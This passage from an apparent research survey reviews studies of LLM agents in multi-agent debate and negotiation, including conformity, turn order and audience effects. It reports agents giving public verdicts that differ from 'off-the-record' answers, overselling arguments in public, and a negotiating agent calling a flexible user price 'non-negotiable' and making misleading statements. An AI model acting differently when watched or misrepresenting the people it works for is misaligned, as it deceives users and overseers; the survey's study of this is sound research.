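A speaker can also address one person for the benefit of another. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, mention this distinction between addressee and audience. Candidates in a televised debate talk to each other, but their audience is the voters. Similarly, a reply addressed to the utilitarian agent may really be meant for the judge.

### When it pays to agree with the opponent

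The best evidence on how an opponent's presence changes what agents say comes from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, published in July 2026. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues assigned professional roles, rather than ethical theories, to two copies of a model and had them discuss a decision in each of three scenarios. In one, the chair of a coalition wants to endorse a climate bill, and another member worries that nobody will enforce it. In the other two, the agents disagree about whether to promote a candidate and whether to submit an unfinished research paper.

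Each debate lasted five rounds. At every turn, an agent gave a public statement, which went into the transcript, and an *off-the-record answer*. The researchers told the agent that the other agent would never see the off-the-record answer. Both responses began with one of two verdicts, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse". The agent had the same role, background and transcript for both, so the verdicts could differ only because of the audience or by chance.

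In 750 debates across ten models, the researchers varied the background but never instructed the agents to agree, persuade or win. In some runs, one agent had a reason to side visibly with the other, such as a past favor or an upcoming grant application. In others, it had a reason to stand by its role, and in the baseline runs it had neither.

This agent's public and off-the-record verdicts differed in 2.8 percent of turns at baseline, 39.9 percent when agreeing was advantageous, and 0.5 percent when the background reinforced its role.

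The models varied widely. When they had a reason to agree, the two verdicts differed in about 9 percent of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below covers seven of the models in the runs where the advantage would come later, as with a grant application.

| Model | Sided with the other agent in public | Sided with it off the record | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|
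| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 7% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 7% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| GLM-5 | 79% | 25% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro agents appear to converge almost completely in their public statements, but their off-the-record answers look like stable disagreement.

But a model may have given in to the pressure even if its public and off-the-record verdicts differ little, because the background about the grant was in the prompt for both and could affect both. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's two verdicts never differed, yet the agent sided with its counterpart in a third of turns both in public and off the record. Off the record, GPT-5.4 went from never siding with the other agent at baseline to doing so a third of the time. An agent that gave way completely in one of the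 three scenarios and not at all in the others would also produce a rate of a third. DeepSeek V3.2 sided with its counterpart more often off the record than in public.

A difference between an agent's public and off-the-record answers does not necessarily mean that it lied in public. In one DeepSeek debate, the agent endorsed the climate bill publicly in all five rounds and opposed it off the record in all five. It criticized the bill's lack of enforcement in both settings. In public, it argued that endorsing the bill was a way to keep "a seat at the table" when regulators later worked out the details. A person could defend that vote in good faith as a compromise.

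The agents also rated 15 statements at each turn, both publicly and off the record. When agreement was advantageous, only 6.6 percent of these ratings switched between agreement and disagreement, compared with 2.6 percent at baseline. The pressure to agree seems to have changed the verdict much more than the underlying assessment.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution against treating off-the-record answers as a model's true beliefs. Calling an answer confidential could prompt the model to write the secret doubts that a character under pressure would have in a story. The word "confidential" didn't have this effect by itself in the baseline, but it might when the prompt also includes a powerful sponsor. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". The agent could see its earlier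 public verdicts in its transcript, so it could have made up this explanation afterwards to account for the mismatch with its off-the-record answer.

Researchers could also collect a third answer after telling the agent that a stranger with no stake in the decision will read it. If that answer matched the off-the-record one, the agent would be adapting to its powerful counterpart and not to readers in general.

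### Firm roles and calmer public statements

The runs that reinforced the agents' roles are closer to a debate between ethical personas, since instructing an agent to reason as a Kantian also gives it a reason to keep its position. In those runs, the agents' public and off-the-record verdicts almost always matched.

The average difference between the public and off-the-record ratings was also close to zero, so there is no sign that these agents exaggerated their positions because the opponent was reading. Matching verdicts alone would not show this, because an agent can become more extreme while staying on the same side. The average is not conclusive, since opposite changes can cancel out.

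In one of these debates, the opponent's presence changed how emotional the agents sounded but not their stance. Two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents disagreed about the climate bill in all five rounds, and neither changed its verdict, in public or off the record. A program scored the text for emotions such as anger, fear and sadness. In round two, the agent opposing the bill sounded angrier and sadder off the record than in public. The agent supporting it sounded more emotional off the record for most of the debate.

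This is the opposite of what one would expect if the agents were performing outrage for their opponents. But the researchers chose this single debate because it had this pattern, so it is weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs.

Some agents oversold their arguments in public. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent supporting the climate bill proposed a conditional endorsement, then conceded off the record that the proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". Its verdict was the same in both places, so a comparison of verdicts would miss this mild exaggeration. The researchers give examples of it but do not report how often it occurred.

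### A judge, and being sure of winning

When there is a judge, a debater can also estimate its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, none of them a contest between ethical theories. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each one, it stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

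Letting debaters see each other's bets made almost no difference. In debates between two copies of the same model, the average bet rose from 64.1 after the opening to 75.2 at the end when bets were private, and from 63.5 to 74.2 when both debaters could see them.

Only one side can win, so the two debaters' bets on their own chances should add up to 100 percent, but their final bets added up to about 150 on average. Debaters who were told in advance that their chance was exactly 50 percent bet an average of 50.0 after the opening, but their average still rose to 57.1. Telling debaters to consider why their opponent might win worked better, limiting the rise to about 3 points.

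Each model bet after writing its latest speech and before reading its opponent's, so one-sided reading might have inflated the bets. If it had, the bets should have come down as the debate went on, because the imbalance became less important. At the first bet, a debater had seen one speech of its own and none from its opponent, and at the last bet it had seen three of its own and two from its opponent.

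The result about publicity concerns only whether the bets were visible, since the debaters could read each other's speeches in every version. Every version also gave the debaters criteria for judging the speeches, so the study has no debates without the prospect of a judge and can't show how a judge affects what debaters say.

More importantly for ethical personas, an agent that bets on winning is predicting the judge's decision. A Kantian agent at −0.3 might bet 80 because its moderate position is easy to defend, while one at −0.9 might bet 40 because it expects the judge to find it fanatical. If an agent's bet rises from 64 to 75 while its stance stays at −0.3, it hasn't polarized. A bet also doesn't measure how sure an agent is that its own verdict is right, since an agent, like a good lawyer, can expect to win with a case it privately doubts.

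Rising bets could still contribute to polarization, because an agent that thinks it is winning has little reason to concede. To test this, researchers could record each agent's stance and bet after every round and check whether agents with high bets soften their stance less in the next round. They could also tell the agents which ethical theory the judge favors. The agents might then adapt their arguments to the judge. For example, a Kantian agent might talk much more about survival rates in front of a utilitarian judge.

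### Changes that agents don't voice

The workplace debates mostly produced public agreement without private agreement. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an October study of factual questions, found the opposite. Ten agents discussed a question for 16 rounds, and one or three of them were told to keep arguing for the same false answer, such as that Muriel Spark, rather than John Wyndham, wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents for its answer in a separate call hidden from the group. A model judge classified what each agent had said in the chat.

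When no agents pushed the false answer, only 0.6 percent of the ordinary agents ended up with it. This rose to 44.8 percent with one agent pushing it and 60.5 percent with three. With three, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of the turns after they had seen it, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7 percent. Agents that held the false answer privately usually hedged about it in the chat or didn't mention it.

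The researchers checked two other explanations. The first was that agents spoke and then changed their minds later in the same round. But in 88 percent of the turns where an agent gave the false answer after the round, it had already given that answer before the round. The second was that agents were only reporting the discussion, because the private question told them to draw on it. When the researchers asked for the agent's own view instead, 86 percent of the false answers stayed false.

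The format of the conversation probably explains part of the contrast with the workplace debates, where every public statement had to begin with a verdict. In the factual discussions, agents could chat without committing to an answer, and the model judge may have missed implied endorsements. But the format doesn't explain all of it, since agents that privately held the true answer rejected the false one in 62 percent of their turns, while agents that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34 percent of theirs.

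Applying these percentages to ethics would be risky. A model that is unsure who wrote a novel has a good reason to listen to others, and the agents pushing a false answer started as a minority, so the others weren't simply yielding to a majority. An agent with an ethical persona also has an instruction it can stick to, which these agents lacked.

But the same mismatch could easily occur in a ventilator debate. A Kantian agent might keep talking about duties in every round, because its persona requires it, while its off-the-record stance moves from −0.5 to +0.1. The transcript would then show stable disagreement even though the agent had drifted. Under the pressures of the workplace debates, the transcript could instead show a conversion that the agent's off-the-record answers contradict. Researchers therefore need to measure both the public and the off-the-record stance in every round, and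 can't assume that the public one is always more agreeable.

What an agent says in public may also affect its later private answers. Huang and colleagues studied agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, before anyone else could influence them. Of those that endorsed the false answer in public, 27.8 percent held it privately after the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those that corrected it. An agent that endorses a false claim may already be unsure of the true answer, so this doesn't prove that the public statement caused the change. If it does, a Kantian agent that makes firm speeches for an audience might become harder to persuade.

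### Answering to one's own side

*Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) reviews two decades of research on negotiators who are accountable to the people they represent. Negotiators are accountable when these constituents will demand a justification, evaluate them or control their rewards. Accountable negotiators consistently made fewer concessions than others and relied more on threats and fixed positions, and they found it harder to reach agreement.

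Representatives seem to compete partly because they assume their own side wants it. In one experiment, groups told some representatives to cooperate, told others to compete, and gave the rest no instructions. Those with no instructions behaved much like those told to compete. A Kantian agent told only that other Kantians are watching would also have to guess what they want, and it might well guess that they want the stereotypical Kantian who never compromises.

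Gelfand and Realo found that the effect of accountability on students in the United States and Estonia depended on how collectivist the students were, meaning roughly how strongly they defined themselves by their relationships and groups. They conclude that accountability leads people to behave in whatever way they have learned to see as normal, which for some is cooperation rather than toughness. Whether people negotiate alone or in a team may matter too. In *Groups and solos in context*, O'Connor (1997) found that accountable negotiators were competitive when they worked alone, but that members of a team each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

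Most of this research is about bargaining, where people have something to gain. The thesis *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability* cites two earlier studies in which role-playing negotiators had both conflicting interests and conflicting ideologies. The conflicting interests explained most of the differences in outcome. Audience effects from bargaining might therefore be weaker or different when a Kantian and a utilitarian have nothing at stake except being right.

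At least one study has given language model agents an audience on their own side. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, over matters such as the price of a used car. In some, one agent represented a user played by another model. The agent could consult this user privately, and the user had to approve the deal. In others, the agent had only a written description of the user's preferences.

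The results resemble the human ones. Agents with a user made smaller concessions in six of the seven games, and their side earned 13.7 percent more on average. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand more often, in 17.4 percent of negotiations compared with 2.9 percent without a user. In one case, the user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

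The agent took a harder line than the person it represented, which is very close to the exaggeration to worry about in an ethical persona. But being watched may not have been the cause. The users never saw the messages between the agents, so the agents weren't performing for them. An agent with a user also had to learn the user's preferences by asking, and could have misunderstood where the user was flexible.

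To separate the effect of a user's presence from that of the user's advice, Pan and colleagues also tested passive users, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings disappeared, so it must have come from what the active users said. Agents made misleading or unfounded statements to the other agent in 2.6 percent of negotiations without a user, 3.7 percent with a passive user and 5.5 percent with an active one. A passive user may therefore change an agent's behavior slightly, but apparently doesn't help it get better deals.

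No published study appears to have given an agent with an ethical persona an audience of people who share its theory. Zohny's ventilator panels voted by secret ballot, but no panel voted openly for comparison, so they don't show how being observed affects an agent. A direct test could tell a Kantian agent that a group of Kantian philosophers will read the debate and decide whether it should keep representing them. In one version the philosophers would value firmness, in another they would value careful judgement, and in a third only the opponent would be reading.

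Suppose the agent's public stance moved from −0.5 to −0.8 for the philosophers who value firmness, but stayed at −0.5 in the other two versions. The agent would then be responding to what it thinks its audience wants, not just to being watched. If its off-the-record stance stayed at −0.5, the agent would be hardening its stance only for show, at least for the moment. If its off-the-record stance also moved to −0.8, and remained there after the researchers removed the audience, the agent would have adopted the harder stance as its own.

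## Turn order, stopping rules and pressure to agree

Turn order and the rule for ending a debate both affect how often agents concede, and which agent does. A Kantian agent that always speaks second has read the utilitarian's answer before it gives its own first answer, so it never states a view independent of its opponent's.

### What each agent has read

Suppose a utilitarian and a Kantian discuss the ventilator for two rounds. If they answer simultaneously, neither sees the other's reply until the round ends. If the order is fixed, the utilitarian always speaks first. The table shows what each agent has read before each answer.

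| Turn | Simultaneous answers | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, utilitarian | The case | The case |
| Round 1, Kantian | The case | The case and the utilitarian's first answer |
| Round 2, utilitarian | The case and both first answers | The case and both first answers |
| Round 2, Kantian | The case and both first answers | The case, both first answers and the utilitarian's second answer |

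The most important difference is in the second row. With a fixed order, the Kantian agent reads an opposing argument before committing to a position.

Suppose the Kantian agent would answer −0.5 on the −1 to +1 ventilator scale if asked alone, but opens at −0.3 after reading the utilitarian agent's survival figures. It has moved by 0.2 before its first turn, and researchers could detect this only by comparing its opening answer with one it gave alone.

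### Why stopping on agreement favors concession

Some debates end as soon as the agents agree, so an agent can end one by conceding but not by holding firm. If the prompt mentions this rule, the model may treat agreement as completing the task.

Stopping a debate at the first agreement would produce extra agreement even if the agents ignored the rule and never persuaded each other. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the agents start out opposed, and in every later round each has a 10 percent chance of giving the other's verdict at random. They agree in a given round if exactly one of them does this, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. If the debate always runs for three more rounds and only the last one counts, 18 percent of pairs end in agreement. If the debate stops at the first agreement within those three rounds, 1 − 0.82³, or 45 percent, do.

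Stopping a debate once the agents agree can also make agents appear to polarize. Suppose half the pairs start 0.6 apart and half start 1.4 apart, for an average gap of 1.0. If the closer pairs all agree in round two and stop, the average gap among the remaining pairs rises to 1.4, although no agent has moved outward. Running every debate for the same number of rounds avoids both problems.

### The same models in two formats

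In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran the same moral debates with agents answering simultaneously and with agents answering in a fixed order. The agents were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they debated 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The agents had no ethical personas, so any disagreement came from differences between the models or from chance.

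Each agent blamed the post's author, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Debates ended when the agents agreed, or after four rounds. The prompt made the correct verdict the top priority and included a warning against switching to an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

When the two models answered simultaneously, at least half of the debates ended in the first round because the models already agreed. The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

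| Pair | Changes by first model | Changes by second model | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT-4.1 rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated, but it readily adopted one it read before stating its own. It changed its verdict in only six of its debates with Gemini. But when the order was fixed and it spoke after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when they answered simultaneously. Gemini also agreed in about 90 percent of debates when it spoke second.

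When Claude spoke after GPT-4.1, the two agreed in the first round only 40 percent of the time, well below 66 percent, so Claude disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's verdict. An agent that moves away from what it has just read could produce mutual polarization. However, Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each condition only once, and Claude showed no such tendency across all their debates combined.

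To combine the debates, they fitted a model that gives each possible verdict $v$ a score. For agent $m$ and dilemma $d$, the score is

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m r_v + \gamma_m^{\text{prev}} n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_m^{\text{within}} n_v^{\text{within}}$$

The first two terms are the agent's general preference for the verdict and how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The variable $r_v$ is 1 if the agent gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The last two terms count how often the verdict appeared in earlier rounds and in the current round so far. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the verdict.

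| Model | The agent gave it last round | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20 percent of the time, it chooses that verdict about 70 percent of the time after one agent has given it in the same round. Under the same conditions, Claude still chooses it about 20 percent of the time.

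Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that hearing a verdict earlier in the round roughly halved the odds that the model would choose it. This is a reason to test whether agents move away from an opponent and not assume that they always move closer, though choosing a different category of blame isn't the same as taking a more extreme stance.

Speaking order also affected the outcome when all three models took part. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 percent of debates ended in GPT-4.1's usual verdict, that only the other party was to blame. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

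Announcing a debate may have changed some answers before any discussion began. Working alone, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27 percent of dilemmas. In the first round of simultaneous debates, before it had read anyone else's answer, it did so in about 51 percent. The solo and debate prompts also differed in other ways, such as the length of the explanation. A solo baseline for a utilitarian–Kantian debate should therefore use the same prompt as the debate, leaving out only the opponent's replies.

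### Do the reasons change too?

The agents' reasons became more similar when their verdicts did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. The researchers measured overlap as the number of values two agents shared, divided by the number of distinct values they cited between them. If each agent cites five values and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

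In debates that went from disagreement to agreement, the overlap rose from 0.27–0.35 to 0.42–0.45, depending on the pair. In debates that never reached agreement, it rose by only 0.02–0.04. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values about personal liberty.

This could mean that the values persuaded them, but an agent that switches verdicts also has to defend the new one, and it may just be reusing the reasons its opponent gave. A further test suggests that citing a value has limited influence on how a debate goes. When the researchers told the models to emphasize empathy, all three cited it much more often, but the number of rounds and the rate of changed verdicts stayed about the same.

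The overlap would be more informative for ethical personas, because a theory limits which reasons count. If a Kantian agent starts to permit the transfer because the first patient agreed to that risk, it may still be reasoning as a Kantian. If it permits the transfer only because 0.8 is more than 0.2, it has adopted its opponent's theory as well as its verdict.

### Groups that accept more harm

Discussion can also move both agents in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared six models working alone with pairs and triads of identical copies, all without personas. Agents rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Solo agents answered once, while group members talked for six rounds with instructions to seek consensus and then rated the action privately.

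Ratings shifted mainly in "personal" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person to help others, for example by pushing a stranger to save five people. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as in solo runs. If 30 percent of solo ratings were 4 or higher, about 44 percent of group ratings would be. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. Ratings of "impersonal" dilemmas, in which someone might flip a switch instead, did not change significantly.

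All six models shifted, but by different amounts. The odds were about five times as high for Gemma 3 and 1.8 times as high for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in triads. These groups did not necessarily endorse the harm, because solo averages on personal dilemmas were on the unacceptable side of the midpoint, ranging from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ.

The researchers tested several explanations. One questionnaire measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm someone for a good cause. The researchers report more impartial concern in groups, but their results for individual models show no significant increases and three significant decreases. The questionnaire results therefore can't show which of the two changed.

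Another set of cases separates attention to consequences, attention to moral rules and a preference for inaction. With all models combined, groups became significantly more accepting only of actions that both had the best outcome and broke no rule. A Kantian could also accept such actions. Among individual models, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some choices with bad outcomes.

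The wording of the arguments didn't explain much either. Groups did sound calmer than solo models, with a classifier labeling 19 percent of group arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 39 percent of solo arguments. But features associated with utilitarian judgment in people, such as abstract language, had little relation to the models' ratings.

One published discussion suggests a simpler mechanism, in which each agent treats the other's last increase as permission for another. Two agents rated a dilemma in which a parent in wartime must hand over one child to be killed or lose both. Their first four ratings were 2, 3, 4 and 5, and they had reached 6 by the end. In private, one went up to 7. They repeatedly argued that a lower score underestimated the "complexity" of the situation, which is not a reason to prefer a higher one. This is only one transcript, but it shows how two agreeable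 agents can escalate without rivalry.

The study had no control condition without discussion, so repeated rating, writing long arguments or the request for consensus could also have caused the shift.

### What a shared shift would do to a utilitarian and a Kantian

If both agents shifted toward permitting withdrawal, the utilitarian's position would become stronger and the Kantian's weaker. If they shifted by the same amount, the gap and the dispersion would stay the same, so the shift could be detected only by measuring each agent's own movement.

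The agents might also move toward each other at the same time. Let $m$ be the shared shift and $c$ the distance each agent moves toward the other. The utilitarian's stance then changes by $\Delta u = m - c$ and the Kantian's by $\Delta k = m + c$, so

$$m = \frac{\Delta u + \Delta k}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{\Delta k - \Delta u}{2}$$

If the utilitarian goes from +0.5 to +0.6 and the Kantian from −0.5 to −0.2, then $\Delta u$ is 0.1 and $\Delta k$ is 0.3. The shared shift is 0.2 and the convergence $c$ is 0.1, so two-thirds of the Kantian's apparent concession came from a shift that affected both agents. A negative $c$ would mean the agents pushed each other apart.

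This calculation assumes that the shift affects both agents equally, but a firm Kantian persona might resist it. A researcher could test this by pairing two Kantians and, separately, two utilitarians. If both pairs move toward permitting withdrawal, a rival isn't needed to explain that part of the movement.

It's unclear whether the ventilator case would produce such a shift. Disconnecting a particular patient resembles a personal dilemma, while writing a hospital policy is closer to an impersonal one. The same two agents might therefore shift when discussing the patient but not when discussing the policy.

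### Pressure from a majority

When agents on a panel hold several ethical theories, one agent can be outnumbered. In an early study of this situation, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss international politics in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion.

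In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the lone dissenter changed its private answer 46 percent of the time, usually to the group's answer. Agents in the majority of four also changed theirs 31 percent of the time, so much of the movement may have been ordinary instability rather than conformity. Having an ally made little difference, since agents in a minority of two changed their answers 44 percent of the time. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single ally greatly reduced conformity.

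Some agents lost their personas as well as their opinions. In a debate about admitting Ukraine to the European Union, the Spanish agent introduced itself as the French one. Baltaji and colleagues found such mismatches in about one of every 200 messages when agents were instructed to collaborate, and much less often when they were instructed to defend their views. They searched only for phrases such as "As a French agent", so they would have missed an agent that kept its label but argued like a different persona, which is probably the bigger worry with ethical personas.

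More recent models also tend to join a majority. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models decide whom a self-driving car should spare in 1,000 dilemmas. The models voted privately, then debated in random order for up to five rounds or until they all agreed, which they did in 94.7 percent of cases. The odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for models that started in the minority as for those that started in the majority.

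Todorov and colleagues report that debate made the group's preferences more extreme, such as the preference for sparing humans over animals. Majority rule can produce this result on its own. If each of five models independently chose to spare the humans in 80 percent of dilemmas, at least three would do so in 94 percent of dilemmas. A group that always adopted its initial majority would then look more extreme than its members, even if the arguments changed no votes. Comparing the final decisions with the majority of the first votes would show whether debate had any further effect.

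Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a conformity benchmark, BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted agents answer each question before the model under test does. When the six gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o missed 24 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. This rose to 38 percent when the six had first answered several earlier questions correctly.

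In the reverse version, the six scripted agents answered the earlier questions incorrectly and the last one correctly. Llama 3 70B then got wrong 70 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 15 percent when the six gave a wrong answer with no earlier questions. Weng and colleagues count both as conformity, but in the reverse version the model moved away from a unanimous group. It may have learned to distrust the group, or a transcript full of wrong answers may have led it to produce another one.

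If distrust was the cause, something similar could happen in a moral debate. A Kantian agent that has rejected five of the utilitarian's claims might then reject a correct survival estimate that it would accept from anyone else.

### Giving in without losing the premise

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still be processing information that supports its old one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this inside four models, using factual questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again, with nobody mentioning Spain.

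As the model began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal activity with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words the activity in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how often the original premise (here, Spain) was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the premise appeared no more often than the unrelated place.

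The test was also repeated with the model's first answer hidden from its transcript. The premise scores below cover only the agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
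| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With their first answers hidden, agents in all four models still represented the original premise while giving the majority's answer. The two Qwen models could also still use the premise. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the original answer became the top choice in up to 41 percent of cases for the smaller model and 19 percent for the larger one, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they strengthened an unrelated place. Gemma and Llama showed no such effect.

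A model can represent a premise without believing it. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could work out "Spain" again whatever it was about to answer. A low score also doesn't prove that a model has abandoned the premise. When a coordinator told the agents which answer to report, the scores in three of the models fell almost to zero, even though the agents had only followed an order.

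For moral stances, the study supports only the conclusion that an agent can change what it says while the considerations behind its old answer remain in its processing. It doesn't show that a Kantian agent that gives in still holds its Kantian position. The Sagrada Familia question has a correct answer that the model had demonstrably learned, whereas no comparable fact lies behind a verdict on the ventilator. Finding "duty" in the agent's internal activity would also prove little, since its instructions tell it to reason about duties.

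A better test would leave a morally relevant fact unstated. For example, the case could say that patients on the east ward had agreed to possible transfers, that patients on the west ward had not, and that the first patient is on the west ward. If the Kantian agent gave in and its activity still pointed to "refused" or "consent", it would still be inferring the fact that mattered to its original objection. The test would not show whether the agent still gave that fact any moral weight.

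### Does agreement under pressure count as reasoning?

A change of answer counts if the agent made it because of a consideration that its theory recognizes. A researcher could check, as with the consequentialist on Zohny's panel, whether the arguments produce the same change without a group present. The reverse test is to have other agents state their verdict without giving reasons. In Ni and Zou's study, the scripted peers only repeated one sentence and offered no arguments, yet up to 90 percent of agents gave in.

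Deferring to other people's verdicts is often reasonable on factual questions when they reached their answers independently, because those verdicts are evidence. But three copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people. The number of utilitarians who favor a transfer is also weak evidence of what Kantian ethics requires.

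Asking agents why they changed their answers isn't a very reliable way to detect conformity. Weng and colleagues questioned models that had followed the group, using the same definition of conformity for each. Llama 3 70B acknowledged being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

Several changes to the protocol reduced yielding, though some backfired in other models:

| Change | Measure | Without change | With change |
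|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's first answer visible | Qwen3.5-4B gives in | 89% | 8% |
| Keep the agent's first answer visible | Llama-3.1-8B gives in | 71% | 90% |
| Tell agents to convince their opponent | GPT-4.1 and Claude never agree | 9% | 18% |
| Describe the agent as an independent thinker | Llama 3 70B stays correct | 29% | 40% |
| Ask the agent to double-check | Llama 3 70B follows a trusted group into error | 44% | 23% |
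| Ask the agent to double-check | Qwen2 72B follows a trusted group into error | 31% | 45% |

"Stays correct" means the model kept the correct answer it had given alone, both with a group that had earned its trust and with one that had earned its distrust.

Having agents answer before they read anything, and keeping those answers in view, looks like the best starting point. It worked in three of Ni and Zou's four models, and it fits GPT-4.1's firmness in simultaneous debates. It also lets researchers record each agent's stance before the opponent can influence it. Removing any request for consensus should help too. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. Their figures show that agreement rose in two of the three pairs, although they write that it didn't rise.

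Telling agents to convince each other is a worse remedy, because it reduces yielding by building opposition into the instructions. A protocol should help an agent resist pressure without making it ignore good arguments, so an experiment needs to test both. In one run, a researcher could tell the Kantian agent midway through the debate that the first patient had agreed in advance to give up the ventilator. In another, the agent would learn only that four other agents favor the transfer. If the agent is reasoning, its objection to the transfer should weaken much more in the first run.
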